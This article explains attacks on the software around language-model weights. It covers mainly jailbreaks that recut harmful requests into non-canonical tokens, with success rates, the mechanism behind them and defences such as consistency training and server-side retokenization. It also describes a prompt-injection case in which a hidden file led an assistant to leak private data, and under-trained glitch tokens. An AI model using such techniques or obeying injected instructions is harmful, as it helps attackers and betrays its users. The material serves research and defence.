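# Attacks on the software around a language model's weights: tokenizers, templates, decoding and sampling

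## What stands between a text and a model's weights?

A large language model is essentially a set of weights, billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are pieces of text that each have a number. Given a sequence of these numbers, the weights only produce a score for every token that could come next. The programs that make up the inference stack write the conversation into one sequence, cut it into tokens, pick each next token from the scores, determine when the answer ends and turn the numbers back into text. The serving system around this stack is everything an operator runs to offer a model, including filters, usage limits and logs.

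Researchers have published attacks on each of these programs. The attacks change a model's output without changing its weights, and some affect whether the model refuses a dangerous request. Developers test their models through one particular inference stack, and the results may not hold for the same weights in another. This complicates safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), because someone has to decide whether a weakness counts against the model or the system that serves it.

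The operator runs the software around a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, and outsiders reach the weights only through the operator's interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them with software of their choice.

### From a message to a list of scores

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Germany?" into a chat application. The application sends the question to the operator as one entry in a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, defines roles for the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and the results of tools (outside programs the model can call).

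A model reads a single sequence of tokens, so a small program called the chat template converts the list of messages into the format the model was trained on. The template marks the start and end of each turn with control tokens, which are reserved for marking structure. After the user's question, it adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates its answer from there. Some interfaces also accept a prefill, which is text the caller supplies as the beginning of the model's answer. The template puts the prefill after the last marker, and the model continues from the end of that text.

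The template is ordinary software that anyone with write access to its file can change. Training determines only which layout the weights are adapted to.

Next the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a method that engineers borrowed from data compression. A small example shows how it builds a vocabulary. Let the sample text hold three words: "tea" five times, "team" three times and "seat" four times. The procedure starts from single letters and counts neighbouring pairs:

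- e+a occurs 12 times
- t+e occurs 8 times
- s+e and a+t occur 4 times each
- a+m occurs 3 times

It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, "ea", and counts again. Now t+ea is the most frequent pair, with 8 occurrences, so "tea" becomes a token too. If the developer stops here, the vocabulary has seven entries: the letters a, e, m, s and t, plus "ea" and "tea". To split a new word, the tokenizer applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "steam", which was not in the sample, starts as s, t, e, a, m, becomes s, t, ea, m and ends as s, tea, m. Real tokenizers usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can represent any input. They keep merging until they have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

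The tokenizer splits "steam" into s, tea, m, which is called the word's canonical tokenization. The same vocabulary can also spell the word as s, t, ea, m. The weights can be used to compute scores for either sequence because they accept any valid token numbers, whether or not the tokenizer produced them.

The developer fixes the vocabulary before training the weights, and the two must then be used together because each token number points to its own set of learned values. A new model can come with a new tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* warns developers that the same text yields about 30 percent more tokens on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

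The software then runs the token numbers through the weights. Slides by the machine-learning educator Sebastian Raschka (2026) use a similar example, the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". The tokenizer turns it into five numbers, the model returns a distribution of scores, and the software samples one token number, which decodes to "Berlin". The software then appends that number to the sequence and runs the weights again for the next token. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

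The raw scores are logits, one for each entry in the vocabulary. The trained weights give the same logits for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines, but training does not determine which token the software picks.

### From scores to an answer

Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens from the scores, one after another. It usually begins by converting logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

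pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. Dividing the logits by T widens the differences between them when T is below 1 and narrows them when T is above 1. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67.

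| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Two of the rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) The tokens stay in the same order at every temperature, but the software chooses one below the top about one time in eight at temperature 0.5 and about half the time at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top token approaches 1.

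Two further settings cut off unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k tokens with the highest scores. Top-p keeps a varying number. According to *Request and Response*, in AWS's documentation for Claude models, the software adds up the tokens' probabilities in decreasing order and stops once the total reaches p. With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the first two tokens in the table reach 0.91, so the software drops the third and rescales the other two to about 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 2, the first two reach only 0.81, so the software keeps all three if it applies the temperature before top-p.

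A caller can sometimes also adjust single tokens with a logit bias, a number added to a token's logit before sampling. On OpenAI's interface it runs from −100 to 100, and values near the ends in effect ban a token or force it. Some services also return logprobs, the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. OpenAI changed how logit bias and logprobs work together in 2024, after researchers had used them to recover part of a model. Constrained decoding allows only tokens that fit a required format or grammar, however high other tokens score.

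Text watermarks can be added at this stage without retraining the model. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that where two words fit about equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather, a random number decides between them. The watermark derives that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, so someone who holds the key can later test a text for the pattern. Raschka describes the same mechanism as a key that seeds pseudorandom scores for the candidate tokens. Anthropic has been adding the watermark to models it had already released. On six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it warns that the watermark may not appear reliably if the caller changes temperature, top-p or top-k.

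Both training and software determine where an answer ends. The vocabulary contains an end token, and training makes it likely at the point where an answer is complete. The software that runs the model in a loop checks for this token and stops generating when it appears. Without that check, the weights would yield scores for another token after the end token. The loop can also stop at limits the caller sets. OpenAI lets callers cap the number of tokens and, on some models, specify up to four stop sequences, which are strings at which the server cuts the answer. The response includes a finish reason, so the caller can tell a completed answer from one that hit the cap.

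Finally, software turns the token numbers back into text and sorts the text into the answer for the user, any written-out reasoning that preceded it, and calls to tools. A tool call is only text in an agreed form until a program recognises it and runs the tool. OpenAI warns that a model may produce malformed calls or invent parameters, and tells developers to validate the arguments in their own code before running anything. The sorting also affects what people see. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, longer notes that the model writes between tool calls are returned in the part of the response reserved for reasoning, where the text is empty by default. Anthropic says that applications that used to display these notes will stop doing so, without any error.

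### What safety training adds

In safety training, a developer adjusts a model's weights on many example requests so that it is likely to refuse dangerous ones and answer the others helpfully. This shifts the logits so that, after a dangerous question, tokens that open a refusal score higher than tokens that open an answer. The software then samples from those scores as it would for any other message, and no separate component checks the request against a rule.

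Training examples normally pass through the developer's own template and tokenizer, and the developer usually tests the finished model the same way. Evidence that a model refuses therefore applies only to inputs prepared and answers sampled in the usual way. Only experiments can show how well the refusals hold up when someone changes the preparation or the sampling, and the answer differs from one step of the stack to another.

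A refusal may also come from software outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 runs with safety classifiers, separate programs that can decline a request, and developers can have another model retry some of the declined requests. OpenAI offers developers an optional moderation model that scores or blocks both inputs and outputs. An experiment that counts a hosted model's refusals therefore measures the whole serving system, unless the experimenter can distinguish the model's own refusals from those of the surrounding software.

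The literature often uses two terms for attacks, jailbreak and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the person writing to the model. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. The user may be the victim. VentureBeat credits the independent researcher Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and reports a typical case. The security firm PromptArmor placed a file with hidden instructions in a folder that a user had opened to Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for working on files, and the instructions led the model to send out private data. The test succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

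### Who controls each step

In the table below, the caller is the person or company that sends requests to the interface, often the maker of an application. People who use the application generally have even less control, since they can only type text or attach files.

| Step | What training fixes | Caller of a hosted model | Operator of a hosted model | Whoever runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
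| Chat template | The layout the weights are used to | Supplies messages and roles; on some older models, a prefill | Writes and runs the template | Can edit or replace it |
| Tokenizer | The vocabulary, which has to match the weights | Usually sends text only | Runs it and decides how to treat text that resembles a control token | Can bypass it and supply token numbers directly |
| Weights | Everything | No direct access | Holds them and can retrain them | Can retrain or edit them |
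| Logits | Their values for a given input | On some models, sees logprobs or adds a logit bias | Sees and can change all of them | Sees and can change all of them |
| Choice of a token | Nothing | Temperature, top-p, top-k or an output format, where the operator allows them | Sets defaults and limits; can add a watermark | Chooses any procedure |
| Stopping | Where the end token is likely | A length cap; on some models, stop sequences | Runs the loop and sets the maximum length | Can ignore the end token |
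| Reading of the output | The form in which the model writes tool calls | Handles the returned text and runs its own tools | Separates reasoning, tool calls and answer; can filter them | Writes or chooses the program |

An operator can change the interface so that callers no longer control a setting, and the change then applies to every caller. For an open-weight model, no such limit applies to the last column, because a developer who publishes weights can recommend a template and sampling settings but cannot enforce them.

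### What Anthropic and OpenAI still let callers set

Both companies let callers control less on their recent models. Anthropic removed prefill first. Its *Claude Platform* (2026), a running list of changes for developers, records that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support it. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, and Opus 4.8, released in May, reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value.

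Later models kept these limits. Anthropic tells developers using Claude Sonnet 5 to remove the sampling settings and guide the model through the prompt instead. In August the company dropped the three parameters from version 1.0 of its Python library, which many developers use to send requests, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error for the sampling settings and for prefill, according to that month's notes. The most recent models, Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted-access counterpart Claude Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November 2026. Anthropic rejects prefill on both and tells callers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

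Few values count as default. For the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1, Amazon's service accepts requests that set temperature to 1.0 or top-p to 0.99, but not both, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A request may also leave both unset, but it may not set top-k.

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also reject forced tool choice, a setting that makes the model call a tool. Most callers can still have the service require answers or tool inputs to follow a schema, a formal description of the fields the output must contain. On Fable 5.2, this feature is unavailable to organizations that manage their own encryption keys.

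The limits vary by model, so a company can offer models with different limits at the same time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models accept a prefill, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects one but accepts changes to the sampling settings.

OpenAI restricts some settings when a model uses reasoning, the text that many newer models produce before the answer. Callers set the amount of reasoning with a "reasoning effort" parameter. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to its GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the logprobs settings from any request in which reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so callers cannot use these settings on either model. On GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, callers can use them if they switch reasoning off. The guide does not list logit bias among the settings to remove. OpenAI's interface reference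 still documents logit bias, along with a general caution that support for parameters varies by model, particularly among reasoning models.

Logprobs have not always worked as documented. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users compared how several GPT-5 models handled requests for logprobs with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned them for the chosen token but gave a server error when asked for two or more alternatives, though one user later found that this request had begun to work on GPT-5.4. A researcher who relies on such a feature may therefore be unable to repeat an experiment a few weeks later, even if the model's name has not changed.

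Anthropic announced the limits on prefill and sampling in its release notes without giving a reason, and neither its guide to Sonnet 5.5 nor OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 gives one, so it is unclear whether these restrictions are a response to attacks. The Sonnet 5.5 guide lists getting around unwanted refusals as one use of prefill that developers now have to replace, and it recommends clear instructions in the user's message instead.

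Anthropic has explained one related restriction. Its newer models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the caller sends back with the next message, and the interface now checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check protects against distillation, the unauthorized use of a model's output to train another model. It explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block, and that a distilled model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The explanation does not mention temperature, top-p, top-k or prefill.

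## Can the same text get a different answer when it is cut into different tokens?

The same text can get a different answer when it is split into different tokens, at least in small open-weight models. Researchers changed only where the tokens in a harmful request begin and end, leaving every letter the same, and got harmful answers that the models usually refuse to give. The attack works only if the attacker can give the model token numbers instead of text. An operator can therefore block it on a hosted model, but not on a copy of the weights that someone else runs.

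### One text, many tokenizations

The example vocabulary above, with the letters a, e, m, s and t and the tokens "ea" and "tea", can spell "tea" in three ways: as "tea", as "t" and "ea", or as "t", "e" and "a". Each occurrence of the word can be split independently, so a text that contains "tea" ten times has at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tokenizations. The number grows exponentially with the length of the text, and real vocabularies have far more tokens. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck give "penguin" as an example in *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025). The tokenizer of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, splits the word into "p" and "enguin", but the same vocabulary also allows "peng" and "uin".

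A tokenizer always returns the canonical tokenization, so a model learns almost entirely from one sequence per text. All the others are non-canonical tokenizations. Ideally the choice between them would not affect the model's output. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, call this ideal tokenization invariance:

f(t₁) = f(t₂) whenever decode(t₁) = decode(t₂)

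Here f is the model's output for a token sequence, and "decode" turns the sequence back into text. The architecture doesn't enforce the equation, and how far models deviate from it varies by language.

Researchers measure a tokenization's distance from the canonical one in two ways. Geh and colleagues count the tokens that have to be inserted into the canonical sequence, but not the deletions. Going from s, tea, m to s, t, ea, m means inserting t and ea, so the distance is 2. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, count how many tokens longer the new sequence is, which gives 1 for the same change. The two cuts of "penguin" both have two tokens, so they are 0 apart by Wolf and colleagues' measure but 2 apart by Geh and colleagues' measure.

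### How much of the meaning survives

Recut text is useful to an attacker only if the model can still understand it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three open-weight models on 20 benchmarks, cutting the questions either at random or into single characters. The table shows the share of its usual performance each model kept.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
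|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models that did best on ordinary text also kept the most of their performance under unusual tokenizations. On some tasks, an unusual tokenization improved the results. Llama-3.1-8B solved 36.5 percent of additions and subtractions with ten-digit numbers under its own tokenizer, which groups digits in threes from the left. It solved 70.2 percent when the researchers grouped the digits from the right, the way people place commas.

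Performance falls as the cuts move further from the canonical ones. Geh and colleagues saw a smooth decline on a quiz of 15 questions, sampling 128 tokenizations at each distance. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random cuts reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with one billion weights by 29.8 percent.

### Harmful requests with different cuts

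Geh and colleagues then tested whether changing the tokenization preserves refusals as well as it preserves meaning. They attacked three open-weight chat models, Llama 3 with one billion weights, Gemma 2 with two billion and OLMo 2 with seven billion. The harmful requests came from three published collections, AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and Masterkey (45). For each request, a search guided by the model's own scores left the text unchanged and selected a tokenization likely to draw out an answer.

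They generated 32 answers per request and graded each answer from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, an automated grader. An answer scores high only if it gives relevant, usable help with the harmful request. Refusals score low, as do answers that comply but are vague or beside the point. The figures below are average scores, so 0.275 does not mean that the attack succeeded on 27.5 percent of requests.

| Model | Tokenization | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
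|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Canonical | 0.023 | 0.176 | 0.272 |
| Llama 3 | Selected by search | 0.275 | 0.517 | 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | Canonical | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| Gemma 2 | Selected by search | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | Canonical | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.231 |
| OLMo 2 | Selected by search | 0.214 | 0.238 | 0.370 |

The score rose in all nine comparisons. The relative increase was largest on AdvBench, where the models gave almost no harmful help with normal tokenization. On Masterkey they already gave some harmful help with normal tokenization, so the changed tokenization accounts for a smaller part of the result.

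Geh and colleagues compared recutting with three earlier jailbreaks that change or add to the text. Recutting beat all three on Llama 3, but on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, at least one of the others scored higher on every collection. The tokenizer is therefore one of several weak points in these models, and not always the weakest. Recutting also made two separate safety classifiers more likely to miss harmful requests.

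In another experiment, on prompt injection, a third party appended an instruction to a harmless user's request, and the model followed it more often when the instruction was recut into different tokens. The attacker in this setup could insert token numbers into someone else's conversation. A web page or an email normally reaches a model as text, which the tokenizer cuts in the usual way, so this result is little evidence about instructions hidden in documents.

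### Why refusals depend on the cuts

When a request is cut into unusual tokens, a model can often still interpret it and give a relevant answer, even if it should refuse. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, and what the model learns about a word's meaning spreads to other ways of cutting the word. Safety training comes later and uses far less data, so refusal stays more closely tied to the canonical tokenization. They conclude that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining.

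Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, cut the same prompt into tokens in different ways and compared OLMo-2-7B's internal activations, the numbers that the weights compute on the way to the logits, at different points in its training. The differences between cuts shrank during pretraining in every layer they show except the last. This fits the claim that meaning spreads early.

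The same study complicates the claim about later training, because the model's success on recut programming problems rose slowly in pretraining and then jumped in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which it learns from example instructions and answers. Zheng and colleagues found a similar jump. Models that had only been through pretraining often answered recut questions on topic but in garbled words. The researchers suggest that these models treat the recut question as misspelled text and continue in the same style. Fine-tuning puts the question and the answer in separate turns, and the model then stops copying the apparent misspellings.

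A comparatively short stage of training can therefore change how a model handles tokenizations it has never encountered, so the small scale of safety training cannot fully explain why refusals fail to carry over. Fluent answering may transfer more easily because the model only has to avoid imitating the form of the question, whereas to refuse it has to recognise something in the question.

Wolf and colleagues looked for that recognition inside OLMo-2-7B by training two probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe separated harmful from harmless requests, a distinction closely tied to whether the model refuses. The other sorted harmful requests into six topics, such as fraud or misinformation. They trained both probes on normally tokenized prompts, then applied them to prompts cut into different tokens. As a control, they used random tokenizations that added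 as many tokens as the attack did.

| Tokenization of harmful requests | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same number of added tokens | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Selected by search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35 percent of the time. Random cuts damage both the topic signal and the refusal signal. The search damages the refusal signal much further, and the refusal probe then classifies about two thirds of the harmful requests as harmless. The activations still carry information about the topic, which remains as readable as it is after random cuts.

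A probe only shows a correlation, so the researchers also changed the activations directly. They calculated the average difference between the activations for harmful and harmless prompts and added it back while the model was answering. On the 80 attacked requests that had produced an unsafe answer, this made the model refuse 78.7 percent and reduced the share of unsafe answers to 5 percent. Adding a random change of the same size left that share at 92.5 percent. The part of the model that turns the signal into a refusal therefore still works, but the recut request does not trigger it. The intervention is not a usable defence, because in a related test it also made the model refuse 55 percent of harmless prompts.

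These results confirm that cutting a text into different tokens can change whether a model refuses it even when the model still understands it, as Geh and colleagues proposed. They do not show that the size of the safety training is the cause.

### How large the effect is

Wolf and colleagues measured attack success rate as the share of 200 AdvBench requests whose answers a separate model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as unsafe. The software always picked the top-scoring token. OLMo-2-7B's rate rose from 0 percent with the canonical tokens to 40 percent under the attack. Cutting the text at random, without any search, succeeded on 22.8 percent of attempts, so an attacker who can submit token numbers does not need to see the model's scores.

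The absolute figures are uncertain. When a person checked 56 answers that Llama-Guard had labeled unsafe, only 39 complied with a harmful request. A different judge gave lower rates for every version of the model, although every version trained on recut text still did better than the original. An earlier draft of the same study reported 56.5 percent instead of 40 percent for the same weights, because the evaluation software left the assistant's turn out of the chat template when generating answers and left out a line break during the search.

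Both groups attacked models with at most seven billion weights. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models handle recut text better on ordinary tasks. This ability could improve or weaken safety, since a more capable model might recognise a recut request as harmful or give a more useful answer to it.

### Recutting the prompt but not the answer

One remedy is to train on text cut in many ways. Steger and colleagues found that this makes models more accurate on recut questions without reducing their accuracy on normally cut ones. Random cuts during pretraining made models only slightly more robust, and fine-tuning on such text added much more robustness. They tested accuracy on ordinary tasks, not refusals.

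Wolf and colleagues proved two results about which part of the text should be recut. The first concerns the answer. Let X be the answer's text, T a tokenization of it drawn at random from a distribution q, and P the probability that the model assigns. The average training loss is then

E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(·|X))] + E[KL(q(·|X) ‖ P(·|X))]

On the right-hand side, E[−log P(X)] is the loss on the text, and H is the entropy of the cuts, which measures how random they are. KL measures how far the model's own distribution over tokenizations is from q, and it cannot be negative. The total loss is therefore higher than the loss on the text by at least H. If the answer is "tea" and all three tokenizations are equally likely, the extra loss is at least log 3, or about 1.10. More training cannot remove this minimum, because the model cannot predict a random cut and can at best learn to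 cut its own answers at random too.

If training recuts only the prompt, the extra term disappears. The lowest possible loss is H(X|Z), the uncertainty about the answer's text given the prompt's text Z, as in ordinary training. The random cuts depend only on the prompt's text and add no information about the answer, so a perfect model could ignore them without increasing its loss.

The experimental results are consistent with the proof. Fine-tuning OLMo-2-7B on heavily recut prompts and answers lowered the attack success rate to 4.5 percent, but 42 percent of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical. When only the prompts were recut, fewer than 0.1 percent of the tokens it wrote were non-canonical. But the proof covers only the best result that training could reach, and a real fine-tuning run can still damage other abilities.

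### Consistency training and its price

Wolf and colleagues used this result to design a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way when its input changes in a way that should not matter. They make two copies of the model and freeze one. The frozen copy receives a prompt in its canonical tokenization, and the other receives the same prompt in several random tokenizations. Training then penalises the second copy when its next-token probabilities differ from the frozen copy's. Nobody has to label prompts or write refusals, because the frozen copy already refuses harmful requests in their canonical tokenization.

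The main run used 5,600 prompts, 1,547 of them harmful. The table shows attack success before and after training, and the change in percentage points on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 40.0% | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
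| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 0.5% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.5% | 9.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |

The training greatly reduces the attack's success on all three models, but the two smaller ones become much worse at following instructions. On OLMo-2-7B, most of the loss may come from fine-tuning itself. In a control run that used only canonical prompts, the model lost 2.0, 4.2 and 6.7 points on the same benchmarks, and attack success was still 32.5 percent. A version of the method that compares internal activations across the answer and the end of the prompt gave the same protection with less harm to the smaller models, which each lost about 13 to 14 points on IFEval.

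Refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous hardly changed on OLMo-2-7B. On Llama-3.2-3B they rose from 6 to 19 percent.

The results depended heavily on which prompts were used in training. Consistency training on harmless prompts alone reduced attack success on OLMo-2-7B only from 40.0 to 31.5 percent, about as much as the control run with no recut prompts. In the final layer, the activations for recut harmful requests did move roughly three quarters of the way towards those for the canonical versions. But the refusal probe still classified only 33.3 percent of the attacked requests as harmful, compared with 92.1 percent after training on both kinds of prompt. The frozen copy has no reason to refuse a harmless prompt, so the other copy isn't trained to preserve refusals. Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse too much, including 46.5 percent of harmless instructions.

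More tokenizations cannot replace more prompts, at least in the version that compares next-token probabilities. On Llama-3.2-3B, with answers sampled at temperature 1, the attack success rate was 2.2 percent after training on the full set of prompts and 6.0 percent after training on an eighth of them. The rate was 20.6 percent when extra tokenizations of that eighth were used in place of the missing prompts.

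The training also does not reliably protect against attacks that change the text. The success rate of a jailbreak that appends text to the request rose from 65.5 to 81.6 percent on OLMo-2-7B and from 46.5 to 73.5 percent on Gemma-3-4B, but fell on Llama-3.2-3B. Only a version of the training that compares activations at the end of the prompt reduced the success of both attacks on all three models, and it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's MMLU score by 29.3 points and Gemma-3-4B's GSM8K score by 54.1 points.

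Even so, brief fine-tuning extended refusals to tokenizations that the earlier safety training had missed. This weakens Geh and colleagues' argument that safety may have to be part of pretraining, though only for this attack and for small models.

### Tokenizing afresh on the server

A simpler remedy is for the operator to accept only text and run the tokenizer on the server, so that the same text always gives the model the same token numbers. If an interface has to accept token numbers, the server can convert them to text and tokenize that text again before passing it to the model. Neither approach requires retraining or reduces accuracy on ordinary requests. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that the attack cannot be used against hosted models that do not take raw token sequences.

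Some hosted services accept prompts as tokens. OpenAI's older completions interface does, although its reference page lists only three older models. Fireworks AI's *POST /completions* also accepts an already tokenized prompt. Such a service is exposed only if it passes the caller's tokens to the model unchanged. Neither group of researchers tested a hosted model.

Geh and colleagues write that re-encoding solves the problem completely only if each text corresponds to exactly one token sequence, so that no information is lost. Real vocabularies do not meet this condition. Even two single tokens can decode to the same string, and the researchers count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

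The loss of information is real, but it does not reopen the attack. Whatever sequence a caller sends, the server reduces it to text, and the tokenizer always cuts that text in the same way. The caller's choice of tokens disappears, which is the purpose of the remedy. (The server must also keep ordinary text from turning into reserved control tokens, which is a separate problem.)

The drawback affects people with a legitimate need for exact tokens. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the website of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, describes one such case. The post comes from the developers of Agent Lightning, an open-source Microsoft Research project for training agents. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model on its own answers and needs the exact tokens it produced. Suppose the model writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, and the training software stores only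 the text. When that software tokenizes the word again, it may get HAV and ING, so the developer trains the model on a sequence it never wrote. The Agent Lightning and vLLM teams added an option to vLLM that returns the token numbers along with the text. NVIDIA's *openai compatible http server on policy correction* describes the same loss of information between calls to a model.

Models rarely write non-canonical tokens. Wolf and colleagues counted about one in 10,000 in a version of OLMo-2-7B they had fine-tuned on ordinary text, but a training run with many long answers would still contain plenty of them. Some developers therefore need token-level access, and services built for training provide it. Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, takes a prompt as a list of already encoded chunks. An operator can offer this access to developers who train models and still accept only text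 from the public.

Re-encoding on the server also doesn't protect against changes to the text itself. Wolf and colleagues replaced random letters in harmful requests and tokenized the misspelled text normally. OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe answers to none of the original requests but to 19.5 percent of the misspelled ones. After consistency training with harmful prompts in the mix, the rate was 1 percent or less, even though the training had included no misspellings. Training can therefore address part of the underlying weakness that re-encoding leaves in place.

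### Why this does not bind users of open weights

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can bypass the tokenizer, so retokenizing text on a server does not constrain them. Safeguards trained into the weights, such as those from consistency training, are still present in the downloaded model.

Protections trained into a model's weights are not permanent, because the user can train the weights further and may weaken the protections without meaning to. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned the original OLMo-2-7B on a common set of harmless instructions and answers, the tokenization attack's success rate rose from 40 to 50 percent. They did not test whether ordinary fine-tuning also weakens the protection from consistency training.

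## What can go wrong in the vocabulary itself?

Some tokens cause errors even when the tokenizer splits the text normally. A vocabulary may contain tokens that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data, and the model often misreads them. An attacker can also plant a disruptive token in a vocabulary that other developers copy. Developers build vocabularies from text, so a published vocabulary reveals something about that text.

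### How a token ends up without training

A developer first builds the tokenizer by running byte-pair encoding on a sample of text, then trains the weights on a much larger collection. Training adjusts each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If a string is common in the sample but rare in the larger collection, it gets a token, and training barely adjusts that token's embedding.

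This can happen with the example vocabulary containing "ea" and "tea", whose sample contained "tea", "team" and "seat". Suppose the model's training data contain "tea" and "team" but no word like "seat". The tokenizer always joins "t" and "ea" into "tea", so "ea" never appears on its own and its embedding stays untrained. If a user later types "seat", the model receives "s", the untrained token "ea", and "t".

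Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found many such leftovers in real vocabularies, along with tokens that came from a single document. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, had published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to one file that illustrated the maximum length of variable names in Java. Some Swiss German words had become tokens because one source file listed solutions to a word game.

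Rumbelow and Watkins had already described some of these tokens in 2023, and the name "glitch tokens" caught on. In April 2024, Li and colleagues analysed 7,895 of them from ten models in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, and used the way their embeddings cluster to find more. In May 2024, Land and Bartolo published an automatic test and results for 24 open-weight models. They prefer the term "under-trained tokens", which names the cause.

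### How to find under-trained tokens

The first of three steps in Land and Bartolo's test turns every token into text and runs the tokenizer on that text. If a different token comes back, ordinary text can never produce the original one, and the test sets it aside as unreachable.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by their embeddings. Many models keep one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for scoring them. In the reading table, a token that never occurs in training keeps its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so a short embedding is a warning sign. Other models use one table for both purposes. There the test relies on the fact that training pushes the embeddings of all tokens that are never the right answer in a similar direction. It measures the distance

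C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

where e is the token's embedding and u is the average embedding of tokens known to be unused. A value near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

In the third step, the software asks the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens. The test confirms a token as under-trained if the model always gives it a probability below 1 percent. On OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, the embeddings closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. Checking only the top 2 percent caught about nine in ten of the tokens that checking the whole vocabulary caught.

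The results support the explanation that the tokenizer and the weights become mismatched when they are trained on different data. The five models below all have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 |
| Phi-2 | Reused from GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | Reused from GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built from the model's own training data | 10 |
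| OLMo v1.7 7B | Reused from GPT-NeoX | 178 |

Across all the models, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary.

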